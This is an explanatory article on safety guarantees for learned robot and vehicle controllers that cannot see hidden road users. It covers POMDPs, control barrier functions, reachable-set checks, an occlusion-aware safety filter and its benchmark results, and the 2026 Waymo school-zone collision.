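# Safety guarantees for learned controllers that cannot fully observe other agents or state their own uncertainty

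## What does a safety guarantee for a learned controller promise?

A controller is the part of a machine that determines what the machine does next, such as how hard a car brakes or where a delivery robot turns. A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters come from training, and nobody can tell from the parameters how it will behave in a given scene. A safety guarantee for such a controller is a proved statement that, under certain assumptions, a specified bad event such as a collision will not happen, or will happen with at most a stated probability. Most of the difficulty is in the assumptions, and it is greatest when the machine moves among people, vehicles or other robots that its sensors only partly detect and whose plans it has no access to.

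The training procedure is usually reinforcement learning. The controller tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one, and the procedure adjusts the controller's parameters to increase the expected sum of rewards. The resulting function from observations to actions is the policy. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s, which allows policies that choose actions at random.

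### A car at a junction

Suppose a car is waiting to pull out of a side road, and a parked van blocks its view of part of the main road. The state is everything that matters for what happens next, which here means the positions and speeds of all road users, including anyone behind the van. The car's actions are to wait, creep forward or go. Its observations are camera images and radar readings, which do not give it the full state.

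The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) defines a POMDP as having states, actions, observations, a reward and two sets of probabilities. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that the scene moves to state s′ when the car takes action a in state s. The observation probability O(z|s) is the chance that the sensors return z when the true state is s. Partial observability means that one observation can fit several states, as when the image of the van looks the same whether or not a cyclist is behind it.

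A good policy then has to use the history of observations, which it can compress into a belief that assigns a probability to each possible state. There are infinitely many beliefs, and Carr and colleagues point out that finding the reward-maximising policy is in general undecidable, even when the entire model is known. In practice, people train recurrent neural networks on histories, which can perform well but doesn't guarantee safety during or after learning.

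A controller may lack several kinds of information about another road user. It may not know whether anyone is there. It may have detected a car but know its position and speed only roughly, because sensors make errors. It may know both exactly but not know the driver's intention, such as whether she means to turn off before the junction. It may also not know her policy, meaning whether she will brake, swerve or hold her speed if the controller's car pulls out in front of her. Better sensors help with position and speed, and with detecting a road user once nothing blocks the view, but no sensor can measure a reaction that has not happened yet.

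In the formal model, the other driver's presence, position, speed and intention can all be hidden parts of the state. Her policy is part of the transition probabilities, since the scene one second from now depends on how she reacts, so a controller that doesn't know her policy is missing part of the model. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, describe a way to represent this gap as part of the state, by listing a finite set of candidate models and adding a hidden variable that indicates which one is true. That helps only if the true model is in the set. If the other driver also adapts to what the car does, the problem becomes a partially observable stochastic game, and they judge realistic cases of such games largely intractable.

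### Chance and lack of knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates repeatedly with the same force but does not reach the same speed each time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. In their example, an engineer knows only that a car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg. Weighing the car would narrow that range, but without further information, they argue, there is no justification for treating the mass as random. The two kinds often occur together. Chance determines whether a cyclist passes the junction in the next ten seconds, and the designer's estimate of how often this happens may also be wrong.

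A policy's action probabilities only set how often it picks each action, so a policy that gives "go" a probability of 0.98 isn't necessarily more confident than one that gives it 0.55. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) classes this kind of randomness separately, as algorithmic uncertainty, and gives the random choice of exploratory actions as an example. Badings and colleagues describe an agent that receives the observation "blue" in two different states, where the right action in one is the wrong action in the other. If the agent picks between the two actions with equal probability whenever it observes blue, it eventually reaches its target with probability 1. The model is fully known, so the 50/50 split doesn't reflect ignorance about how the world works. The split also isn't an estimate of which state the agent is in, because a 90/10 split would also reach the target with probability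 1.

The opposite case, high confidence in an unfamiliar scene, is more dangerous. A network returns action probabilities for any input, including a scene unlike anything in its training, and the reward objective does not tie those probabilities to how often similar scenes came up. The network may therefore assign an action a probability of 0.98 whether it trained on a million similar junctions or none.

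Measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately requires additional methods. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets the task of learning separate estimates of the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the predicted reward, in addition to the action. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses quantiles of the return (the discounted sum of rewards) under many plausible settings of the network's parameters. Epistemic uncertainty is the variance of each quantile across the settings, averaged over the quantiles. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance across quantiles after each quantile has been averaged over the settings; the spread from a single setting would mix the two kinds. Both methods estimate uncertainty about reward, so neither gives the probability that a cyclist is behind the van.

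### Forms of guarantee

"Safe" can mean several things in this literature, and the differences are large enough to set side by side.

| Form | What it states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No violation under listed assumptions | The bad event never happens, at any step | Whether the assumptions hold on the road, and how much caution the proof costs |
| Violation with probability at most δ | Over a stated period, the chance of the bad event is at most δ | Which situations make up the δ, and whether deployment matches the distribution behind it |
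| Expected cost below a limit | Averaged over many runs, the total cost stays below d | How bad one run can be, and what happens while training is still going on |
| Measured failure rate | In so many test runs, the bad event happened so many times | Conditions outside the test, and failures too rare to show up in it |

Kushwaha and colleagues treat a limit on expected cost as standard in safe reinforcement learning. The model, a constrained Markov decision process, has a cost c(s,a) alongside the reward. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected discounted cost, E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)], is at most d. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still cause rare disasters if its cost on other runs is low enough. Some researchers instead limit a risk measure,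 such as the mean cost in the worst few per cent of cases.

One can try to turn an expected cost into a failure probability by assigning a cost of 1 to entering a failure state and 0 to everything else. Kushwaha and colleagues say the expected cost is then "essentially" the discounted probability of failure, but discounting makes later failures count for less. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 adds 0.37 to the sum, and a crash at step 500 adds less than 0.01. A limit of δ on the discounted sum is therefore weaker than a limit of δ on the probability of crashing during the trip.

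Guarantees during training are looser still. Constrained policy optimization, a training algorithm from 2017, bounds the cost of each new policy. The bound, as reproduced by Kushwaha and colleagues, allows the cost to exceed the limit d by at most √(2κ)·γ·ε/(1−γ)². Here κ limits how far one update may move the policy, and ε is the largest expected change in cost, in any state, from replacing the old policy's action there with the new policy's. For γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, the bound allows an excess of about 1,400 times ε. Actual violations may be far smaller, but the proof does not show that they are.

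The probabilistic form has a different weakness. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on functions that prove a system safe, warns that probabilistic checks of a learned function certify only a violation rate over a distribution. These checks can miss the worst case, and they no longer hold if the environment changes or others interact with the system differently. For example, a car's guarantee may no longer hold when it meets drivers from a different city.

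### Safety filters and the barrier condition

Training alone rarely delivers the strictest guarantee, which is that no violation occurs at any step. To achieve it, designers usually add a safety filter, a runtime component that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it cannot be shown to be safe. The filter has to check for more than an immediate collision. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes looking ahead as the basic problem of safety-critical control, because an action that violates nothing now can still lead to a state from which no action avoids failure. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a wall three metres away has not yet crashed, but it cannot stop in time.

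Wang and colleagues divide a safety filter into a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, a monitor that tests the proposed action, and a rule for intervening. If the system starts in a set of safe states where the fallback can keep it, and the filter rejects every action after which the fallback could no longer keep it there, a safe action is available at every step. One kind of filter switches to the fallback only at the edge of the safe set, which interferes least but can make the motion jerky. Filters built on control barrier functions correct the action earlier and more smoothly.

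Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard statement. Take a smooth function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. It is a control barrier function if in every state some permitted input achieves

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set h is large, and the condition lets it fall quickly. Near the edge h is small and may fall only slowly. On the edge itself h = 0, so the right-hand side is zero and h may not fall at all, which means that the state cannot cross. If α(h) = kh for a constant k, then h can shrink no faster than exponential decay, and exponential decay from a positive value never reaches zero. The filter picks the input closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the inequality. The theorem also needs some regularity: the gradient of h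 must not vanish on the edge, and the filtered controller must not jump.

For example, a car is approaching a stop line at distance D and speed v, and its brakes can decelerate it at up to b. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), so h = D − v²/(2b) is the room left over. If the car's acceleration is a, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/b), and with α(h) = kh the condition becomes a ≤ b(kh/v − 1). At 12 m/s with b = 6 m/s², the car needs 12 m to stop. At 20 m from the line, h is 8 m. With k = 1 per second, the filter requires braking of at least 2 m/s², while with k = 2 per second it allows acceleration of up to 2 m/s². At 12 m from the line, still at 12 m/s, h is zero and the filter allows only full braking, whatever the value of k.

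The filter requires the state (here D and v), the dynamics (how h responds to an input), and the input limits (here b). If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², a car 12 m from the line and travelling at 12 m/s crosses it at about 7 m/s even with the brakes fully on. The condition does not depend on how sure the policy is of its proposal, and the policy can be any function.

A weaker guarantee can survive errors in the dynamics. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a relaxed version of the safe set, though not necessarily the set itself. Unchecked assumptions are harder to handle. Wang and colleagues tested a filter on a benchmark built around a small-scale race car, using a simplified model of the vehicle. The proof requires the decay rate k to be smaller than the rate at which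 a lower-level controller corrects its tracking errors. That rate was difficult to quantify, so they chose low values of k and measured how often runs were safe. With k = 1, every run was safe and the car passed 120.8 gates on average. With k = 2, 98% of runs were safe and the car passed 125.5 gates. With a small extra margin, all runs were safe again and the car passed 124.9 gates. Because the assumption about k was not checked, the evidence for safety was the measured rate of safe runs rather than the proof.

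Other agents make the same requirements harder to meet. If a cyclist is hidden or another car's position is uncertain, the controller doesn't know the full state. A driver's unknown intentions and reactions leave the dynamics uncertain too, since her next move changes h just as the controlled car's own braking does. Control theorists usually treat her as a bounded disturbance or an opponent and require safety against everything she could do, so they need a bound on her possible actions.

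### What the field lists as open

Kushwaha and colleagues end their survey with five open problems: avoiding all violations throughout training, safety under partial observability, decentralised safety, safety among agents with competing goals, and safety when the environment or the set of agents changes over time. They say decentralised safety is hard because the constraint concerns several agents at once. If every pair of drones must keep a minimum distance, no single drone can evaluate the whole constraint from its own view. With limited communication, it may also learn of another drone's move too late to react.

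Their example of partial observability is a car that cannot see around corners. A designer can require safety in every state consistent with the observations, which they consider very strict and potentially too conservative, or accept a high probability of safety given the belief about the state. They call the problem "largely open", which seems right for learning algorithms in general but is too pessimistic for some narrower problems, where a designer can bound how fast a hidden road user moves and build a filter for the blocked view that enforces the strict requirement.

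## What can be guaranteed against agents the controller cannot see?

A controller chooses its action from what it has observed so far, so it acts the same way in two situations that have produced identical observations. If no single action is safe in both, the controller fails in at least one of them. This is true of neural networks, hand-written programs and human drivers, and more training does not change it.

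Suppose a car has pulled halfway across a main road and stopped in the near lane, and another car close behind prevents it from reversing. A lorry blocks its view of the far lane, and a bend hides traffic approaching in the near lane. Driving on leads to a crash if a vehicle is approaching in the far lane, and staying put leads to one if a vehicle is coming round the bend too fast to stop. In each case the other action is safe, but the sensors return the same readings in both cases until it is too late to act. Choosing at random doesn't help much, because a controller that drives on with probability p crashes with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, and at least one of these is one half or more.

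Better inference helps only when the controller's observations depend on whether a hidden agent is there. *Inferring Occluded Agent Behavior in Dynamic Games from Noise Corrupted Observations* (Qiu and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) uses the behaviour of visible road users as evidence about hidden ones. For example, if the car in the next lane slows down for no visible reason, there may be something in front of it. The method assumes that all agents are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none could lower its own cost by changing only its own plan. It then searches for the hidden trajectories that best explain the visible ones. A planner weighs the possibilities that a hidden agent is or isn't there by their probabilities and minimises the expected cost. In simulation, this was safer than ignoring hidden agents. But the driver in the next lane may not have seen the hidden car either, in which case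 she doesn't brake and the controller can't distinguish this situation from one with no hidden car.

### Inevitable collision states

The car in the junction could have waited safely in the side road, whatever was coming. A guarantee against hidden agents therefore has to restrict where the controller goes, and how fast, before any of them come into view.

A robot is in an inevitable collision state if it will collide no matter what it does from then on. The speeding car three metres from a wall in the previous section is in such a state. Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018) apply this idea to space the robot hasn't observed yet in *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*. They call a policy safe if every action it returns is collision-free in every environment consistent with the robot's observations so far, so a policy with even a small probability of collision does not qualify.

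They then show that a safe policy must never enter an inevitable collision state with respect to unobserved space. If it did, the robot would collide in an environment where all the unobserved space is solid. That environment is consistent with everything the robot has observed, so the policy would not be safe. Their example is a robot whose stopping distance at top speed is longer than the range of its sensors. Accelerating to top speed is the fastest plan if the way to the goal is clear, but it is unsafe even if prior information suggests that there are no obstacles, because the robot cannot check this in time to stop.

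The policies that Janson and colleagues construct can use any learned guess about the unobserved space to choose among the safe actions. A wrong guess leads to delay but not to a collision. However, the proof assumes noiseless sensing, exactly known dynamics and obstacles that do not move.

Avoiding inevitable collision states in each possible world is necessary but not sufficient. The car in the junction was not in an inevitable collision state in either case, since each case had a safe action, but the safe actions were different. With static obstacles, one check covers all the possible worlds, because a path that stays out of all unobserved space avoids every obstacle that might be there. Most methods for moving hidden agents take the same approach. They compute the reachable occupancy set, which is every position that a hidden agent could occupy at a given future time, and look for a manoeuvre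 that stays out of all of it. This is stricter than necessary, since a robot that will soon see more could decide later, but it makes the calculation manageable.

### Speed, sight distance and passive safety

For a car driving towards the edge of what it can see, the requirement becomes a speed limit. Let d be the distance to the nearest point where an unseen obstacle could be, τ the delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. The car covers vτ during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so it stops in time if

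vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d, or equivalently v ≤ a(√(τ² + 2d/a) − τ).

With τ = 0.5 s and a = 6 m/s², a sight distance of 12 m allows about 9.4 m/s (34 km/h), 4 m allows about 4.6 m/s (16 km/h), and 1 m allows about 1.6 m/s, a walking pace. As the sight distance d goes to zero, so does the permitted speed, however good the controller is.

This formula assumes that the hidden obstacle stands still. If it could move towards the car at speed w, the distance it would cover while the car stops, w(τ + v/a), must also fit within d. At 12 m of sight distance, a pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.5 m/s reduces the permitted speed from 9.4 to 8.0 m/s, and a vehicle approaching head-on at 14 m/s reduces it to 1.7 m/s.

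Even then, the inequality only ensures that the car has stopped by the time the other vehicle arrives. If the other driver doesn't brake, she hits a stationary car. The controller can influence only its own car's speed, and no choice of speed can prevent this collision. Many guarantees in this area therefore promise only passive safety, meaning that the robot is at rest if a collision takes place.

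This promise is weak for a car, because a car that stops across a busy lane fulfils it. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, criticise earlier work for promising nothing more. They consider a full stop in town a safe state only while the car is not merging into or crossing another lane. Before merging or crossing, the car must establish that there is a large enough gap in the traffic.

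### Checking a plan against every possible hidden vehicle

Orzechowski and colleagues turn this into a procedure that a planner can run several times a second. It starts from a map of the lanes and an outline of what the sensors can currently see. Wherever the outline cuts across a lane, a vehicle could be just beyond the cut. The procedure discards irrelevant cuts, such as those on lanes that never meet the car's route or that lead away from it. Keeping an irrelevant cut takes extra computing time but does not affect safety.

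At each remaining cut, the procedure places one imaginary vehicle that may be anywhere along the cut, point up to 22.5° to either side of the lane direction, and travel at any speed from zero to 110% of the speed limit. It then computes two regions the vehicle could occupy at each later moment, one bounded by the largest acceleration that tyres allow (10 m/s² in the tests) and the other by following the lane at no more than that top speed, and keeps their overlap. With a speed limit of 14 m/s, the imaginary vehicle can get about 35 m down the lane in the 2.25 s that the planner looks ahead.

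The planner proposes a trajectory in two parts, an intended motion for the next 0.1 s followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. If the whole trajectory stays clear of every reachable set, the car carries out the first 0.1 s and the planner repeats the check. If not, the planner changes the intended motion and tries again. If no trajectory passes, the car follows the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous round, which has already passed. The safety argument is by induction, since a car that starts with a verified fail-safe manoeuvre always has one.

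The choice of fail-safe manoeuvre strongly affects how the car drives. Orzechowski and colleagues used braking at 4 m/s², which stops a car from 9 m/s in 2.25 s. Braking at 2 m/s² would be more comfortable but would double the time to 4.5 s, in which the imaginary vehicle could travel 69 m. The simulated sensors reached only 50 m, so even on an open road, an imaginary vehicle just beyond their range would count as a threat.

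The method was tested in simulation at three junctions based on real ones in Germany. At one, a shipping container hid the road that the car wanted to join until the car was about 2 m from the merge. A planner that considered only visible vehicles drove at full speed for 2.1 s and then braked as hard as it could, which was too late if the other driver was speeding by 10% and didn't react. When the planner also considered the imaginary vehicles, the car slowed down early and stopped to give way. If nobody had been coming, it could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 m/s.

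In another test, the car slowed more than it needed to when a passing vehicle briefly blocked its view of a lane. Part of the lane had been visible and empty a moment before, but the method kept no record of this, so it allowed for a vehicle anywhere behind the obstruction. Tracking the empty space over time would shrink the sets without weakening the proof.

Tests at three simulated junctions show that a vehicle can drive using the method, but they provide little evidence of how often its assumptions hold. The method assumes perfect detection within sensor range, an accurate map, and hidden vehicles that exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%. It also ignores lanes without right of way, so the guarantee does not cover a driver who runs a stop sign. The speed and right-of-way assumptions come from traffic rules rather than physics, and without them the reachable sets would often be too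 large for the vehicle to proceed. The tests also placed hidden agents only in lanes, so they did not include pedestrians stepping out between parked cars.

### A filter for the blocked view

Orzechowski and colleagues build the safety check into the planner. A learned controller needs a separate safety filter, which *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) builds from control barrier functions. The filter works in five steps.

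It first encloses each unseen region in a convex polygon. A point q lies inside the polygon if aₗ·q ≤ bₗ for every side l, where aₗ is the outward unit normal to that side.

Next it grows the polygon. If hidden obstacles move at no more than a speed v̄, then s seconds from now they can have left the region by at most v̄s. Adding a radius r for the sizes of the robot and the obstacle, for sensing errors and for any extra clearance, the filter treats as occupied every point with

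aₗ·q ≤ bₗ + r + v̄s for every side l.

The filter also moves the polygon's sides outwards by v̄ times the time since the last observation. The robot is clear of the polygon if it lies beyond at least one side, and its margin is the largest distance by which it lies beyond any side. Kim and colleagues replace this maximum with a smooth approximation that never exceeds it, so any error is on the cautious side.

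The third step is to simulate a backup manoeuvre, such as braking and moving away, from the robot's current state over a short horizon T. At every moment s of the simulation, the robot has to be outside the polygon grown for that moment.

The fourth step requires the manoeuvre to finish in a terminal set, a set of states in which the backup policy can keep the robot clear indefinitely. Stopping outside the polygon is not enough, because the polygon keeps growing after T and will soon contain the robot. States that pass the third and fourth steps form the recoverable set.

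In the last step, the filter finds the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed by solving a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. An action is permitted if every margin ξ along the backup manoeuvre, as well as the margin of the terminal set, satisfies the barrier condition from the previous section, dξ/dt ≥ −α(ξ).

A small example shows why stopping is not enough here. A robot is moving at 1 m/s towards an unseen region whose edge is 3 m away. It can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², hidden obstacles move at up to 1 m/s, and r is 0.6 m. The occupied region begins 2.4 m ahead now and will begin 0.4 m ahead of the robot's current position in two seconds. If the robot brakes to a halt, it stops 0.5 m ahead of its starting point and is inside the region after two seconds. If it keeps accelerating backwards after stopping, it is back at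 its starting point after two seconds, 0.4 m clear of the region and retreating at 1 m/s. The region grows at the same speed, so in open space the robot can keep its distance for as long as necessary. The current state is therefore recoverable if the backup manoeuvre includes reversing, but not if the robot only brakes.

The filter thus guarantees that the robot will not collide with a hidden obstacle at all, which is stronger than passive safety. This guarantee holds only if the robot has room to retreat and is about as fast as the obstacles it must avoid.

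### The theorem and its assumptions

Kim and colleagues prove that the robot always stays in the recoverable set, that the quadratic program always has a solution, and that the robot avoids any hidden obstacle whose motion the prediction covers. The proof depends on all of the following:

1. The robot's dynamics are known and smooth, and its acceleration depends linearly on the input.
2. Hidden obstacles never exceed the speed v̄, and the grown polygons contain every place where an undetected obstacle could be. The radius r is large enough for all sizes and errors.
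3. Between observations, the region predicted for a fixed future moment never gets larger as that moment approaches.
4. The terminal set is verified: under the backup policy, a robot that is in it stays in it while the polygons grow.
5. The margins and the backup policy are smooth, the backup policy respects the input limits, and the backup manoeuvre is defined over the whole horizon.
6. The robot starts in the recoverable set.
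7. Whenever new observations change the prediction, the robot's current state is in the new recoverable set.
8. The filter enforces its conditions at every instant of the horizon, and the resulting control is regular enough for the motion to continue without a breakdown.

The core of the proof is that the quadratic program always has at least one solution, the backup action. If the robot follows the backup manoeuvre, it moves along a path that the filter has just checked. By assumption 3, the regions predicted for each moment along that path have not grown, so no margin shrinks and the backup action still meets the conditions.

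Assumption 7 matters more than its place in the list suggests. A designer can try to establish Assumptions 1 to 5 in advance, but Assumption 7 must hold at every future update, and the filter does nothing to ensure that it does. When an obstacle moves between the robot and open floor, a new unseen region can appear close to the robot, and a state that was recoverable a moment ago may no longer count as recoverable. If so, the theorem provides no guarantee from then on.

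### What the trials measured

Kim and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated robots in a space of 30 by 30 metres. One is a unicycle model, which drives forwards at up to 1 m/s and turns at a limited rate. The other is a double integrator, which can accelerate in any direction at up to 1 m/s² and so takes time to stop. Both could see 10 m in every direction unless something blocked the view, and had to reach a series of waypoints among moving obstacles, some of which started out hidden behind others. For each robot and each number of obstacles, the researchers generated 100 scenarios and ran every method on the same ones. A trial succeeded if the robot reached all its waypoints without a collision and without the controller running out of permitted actions.

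Among the methods that enforced all their constraints strictly, OcclusionCBF had the highest success rate in every setting. With the most obstacles, it succeeded in 86% of unicycle trials (30 obstacles) and 70% of double-integrator trials (50 obstacles). It was also much faster than the planners it was compared with. Most of those use model predictive control (MPC), which optimises a new short trajectory at every update.

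| Method | How it treats obstacles out of view | Computing time per update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier-function filter | Ignores them | 0.6–0.8 ms |
| OcclusionCBF | Grown region and a backup manoeuvre | 1.6–4.5 ms |
| Single-hypothesis MPC | One trajectory against a combined risk region | 7.3–15.4 ms |
| OACP | An exploring and a fallback trajectory, planned together | 76.9–89.4 ms |
| Control-Tree MPC | A plan that branches over several hypotheses | 48.3–117.0 ms |
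| OA-MPC | Reachable sets inside the planner, with a stop at the end | 69.2–186.9 ms |

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to OA-MPC, because its original formulation assumes that the things blocking the view don't move.

The method failed in 14 or 30 trials out of 100 despite its proof of safety because the program that ran in the trials differed slightly from the one in the theorem. It enforced the conditions at a finite number of moments along the backup manoeuvre, so it could miss a violation between two of them. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.05 s, in which a robot and an obstacle moving towards each other at 1 m/s each close 10 cm. The theorem also concerns hidden obstacles, while a collision with any obstacle, including one in plain view, counted as a failed trial.

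The terminal set is a larger departure. Instead of a verified set, the benchmark used a simpler rule that the robot must end the backup manoeuvre with a fixed extra clearance from the grown region. This rule does not satisfy assumption 4, because the region keeps growing and a robot standing still at exactly the required clearance breaks the rule an instant later.

The benchmark also leaves too little room for the double integrator. The simulated manoeuvre lasted 0.25 s, but the robot takes 1 s to stop from top speed. If it brakes for 0.25 s while heading straight for the region, it is still moving at 0.75 m/s at the end, while the edge of the region moves toward it at 1 m/s. Reducing this closing speed of 1.75 m/s to zero at 1 m/s² takes about 1.5 m. The benchmark required 0.5 m, which is the braking distance from top speed if the region stood still. A state could therefore pass the check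 even though the robot could not avoid failing it later.

When that happens, or when an update puts the robot outside the new recoverable set, the quadratic program may have no solution, which means the filter finds no permitted action. The benchmark counted this as a failure, though it does not mean the robot crashed. The safety proof no longer applies, but the robot still has to do something, and a designer has to decide what. Hard braking is an obvious candidate, but the theorem does not cover it.

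Kim and colleagues also tested a version in which the filter could violate the terminal condition at a penalty. It had a higher success rate than the strict version in the denser double-integrator settings. This suggests that the terminal condition ended some of the strict version's trials, and that the robot would often have got through if the filter had let it continue. The relaxed version has no guarantee, so anyone choosing between the two for these settings has to decide whether to rely on the strict version's proof or the relaxed version's higher measured success rate.

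The hardware test reproduced a blind crossing, modelled on a real accident in which a bus hid an approaching vehicle from a pedestrian. One small wheeled robot drove towards a crossing while another approached from behind a wall. With the ordinary barrier-function filter, the first robot followed its nominal command until it detected the second, then collided with it. With OcclusionCBF, it steered away from the hidden area before detecting anything and reached its goal. Kim and colleagues present this as a demonstration and report no failure rate, so it supports the claim that the filter acts early on real hardware but provides little evidence of reliability.

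All these methods assume a hidden agent may be present, regardless of how likely that is. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) instead bounds the total probability of a collision over the robot's lifetime, which permits more movement but requires a probability model of the obstacles.

### A child behind a stopped car

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest official account is a preliminary statement from the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m., five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the fifth vehicle, moved towards its front and crossed the road quickly through the gap behind a large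 SUV. The empty taxi was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone. It braked but hit her with its front right side. She had minor injuries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), fire department responders evaluated and released her.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to Waymo's own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, and it presents the difference as a safety benefit. The Robot Report pointed out that this was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video. The NTSB's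 preliminary account, based on footage from the car and a school camera, has since confirmed the initial speed of about 17 mph and the braking, but it gives no speed at impact.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 28 January. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The investigation will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians around it. It also covers how the system is meant to behave near schools and what Waymo did after the impact. The NTSB's preliminary account does not yet name a probable cause.

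Waymo and the regulator are addressing different questions. Waymo appears to compare how well the car and a hypothetical human driver would brake from the moment the child comes into view, with the car already at 17 mph. If both brake at 6 m/s², the gap between 6 and 14 mph at impact corresponds to the human starting to brake about a third of a second later, which is a plausible advantage for a machine. The regulator is also asking whether the car should have been travelling at 17 mph at all. The worst-case methods would have intervened in that earlier choice of speed, which mostly determines the outcome once a child is visible.

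With the braking figures used earlier, a car at 17 mph needs about 8.6 m to stop, so it can stop in time for a child who steps out 10 m ahead but not for one who steps out 5 m ahead. To be safe wherever along the queue the child appears, the car must be able to stop before she reaches its path. If g is the sideways gap between the queue and the car's path, and c is her running speed, this requires τ + v/a ≤ g/c. For a child running at 3 m/s, a gap of 3 m allows a speed of 3 m/s and a gap of 2 m allows 1 m/s. At 1.5 m or less, no speed is slow enough, so a car that passes the queue cannot guarantee even passive safety. On a narrow street, a designer who wants the car to get past has to assume that no child will run out at the worst moment, or accept some probability that one will.

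## Does a controller have to quantify its own uncertainty to be safe?

The filters described so far don't use the policy's confidence, so a controller can be safe without measuring its own uncertainty. But a filter relies on a model of the robot, its sensors and the other agents, and someone has to know how wrong that model can be.

### Why the proof does not depend on the policy

Let S be a set of safe states, and let A(s) be the set of actions that the filter permits in state s. Suppose that:

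1. the system starts in S;
2. in every state s in S, A(s) contains at least one action;
3. after any permitted action in any state in S, every state that can follow is also in S;
4. the machine carries out only permitted actions.

If the system is in S now, at least one action is permitted (2), the machine carries out a permitted action (4), and the next state is in S (3). Since the system starts in S (1), it never leaves. None of the four conditions involves the policy, so the guarantee holds whether the policy is a trained network, a random number generator or an opponent trying to cause a crash.

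*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) calls such a proof policy-agnostic. The designer verifies a simple backup controller instead of a neural network, and can retrain the network without invalidating the proof.

The safety guarantee depends mainly on condition 3. The states that can follow an action depend on how the machine responds, what state it was really in, and what everyone nearby does next. If a warehouse robot's filter assumes that people move at no more than 1.5 m/s, a worker running at 4 m/s violates condition 3, and a better policy would not fix that.

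### What a fixed model leaves undetected

A filter with a fixed model keeps using that model after it stops being accurate. In the wet-road example from the first section, the filter keeps permitting speeds from which the car can no longer stop in time, unless something compares the predicted deceleration with the measured one. This is the main argument for measuring uncertainty. The same measure can determine when to hand over to a backup controller and how wide the safety margins should be. A margin based on measured uncertainty can shrink on dry asphalt, whereas a fixed margin must always be wide enough for ice.

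These uses require an accurate estimate of uncertainty. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict from recent camera images whether a car will stay on its track. They require the predictions to be calibrated, so that events forecast with probability p happen in about a fraction p of cases. Ordinary training does not ensure this, and they note that deep networks are often overconfident.

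Some designers build the safety check from a learned risk estimate. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that uses a network to estimate the near-term risk of a violation for each candidate action. The controller discards actions above a risk threshold and picks the most valuable of the rest. If none is left, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. In simulated insulin dosing, the controller took 4.4 ms per decision, compared with 61.9 ms for a planner that maintains a belief over hidden states.

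The price is that the estimate's error now enters the analysis. Liu and colleagues bound the gap between their action values and those of an ideal safe learner by

ε_proxy/(1−β)² + ε_λ/(1−β) + ε_ρ/(1−β).

Here ε_ρ is the error in the risk estimate, ε_proxy is the loss from using only a recent window of observations, ε_λ is a mismatch between two penalty terms, and β is the discount factor. With β = 0.99, the bound multiplies the risk error by 100 and the loss from the short window by 10,000. The bound limits an error in value, not the probability of a violation.

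### Why an expected-cost limit does not protect a single trip

Training might instead make the policy safe enough to need no filter. The usual approach is to limit expected cost, as described in the first section. If the limit is 0.01 crashes per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred satisfies it, so a fleet making 10,000 trips a day could have 100 crashes a day without exceeding the limit.

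The crashes need not be spread evenly across trips. If 1% of trips pass a school at closing time, a policy that crashes on all of those trips and no others also satisfies the limit. The constraint does not give the controller a quantity to check during a trip, such as a risk that rises as the car approaches the school.

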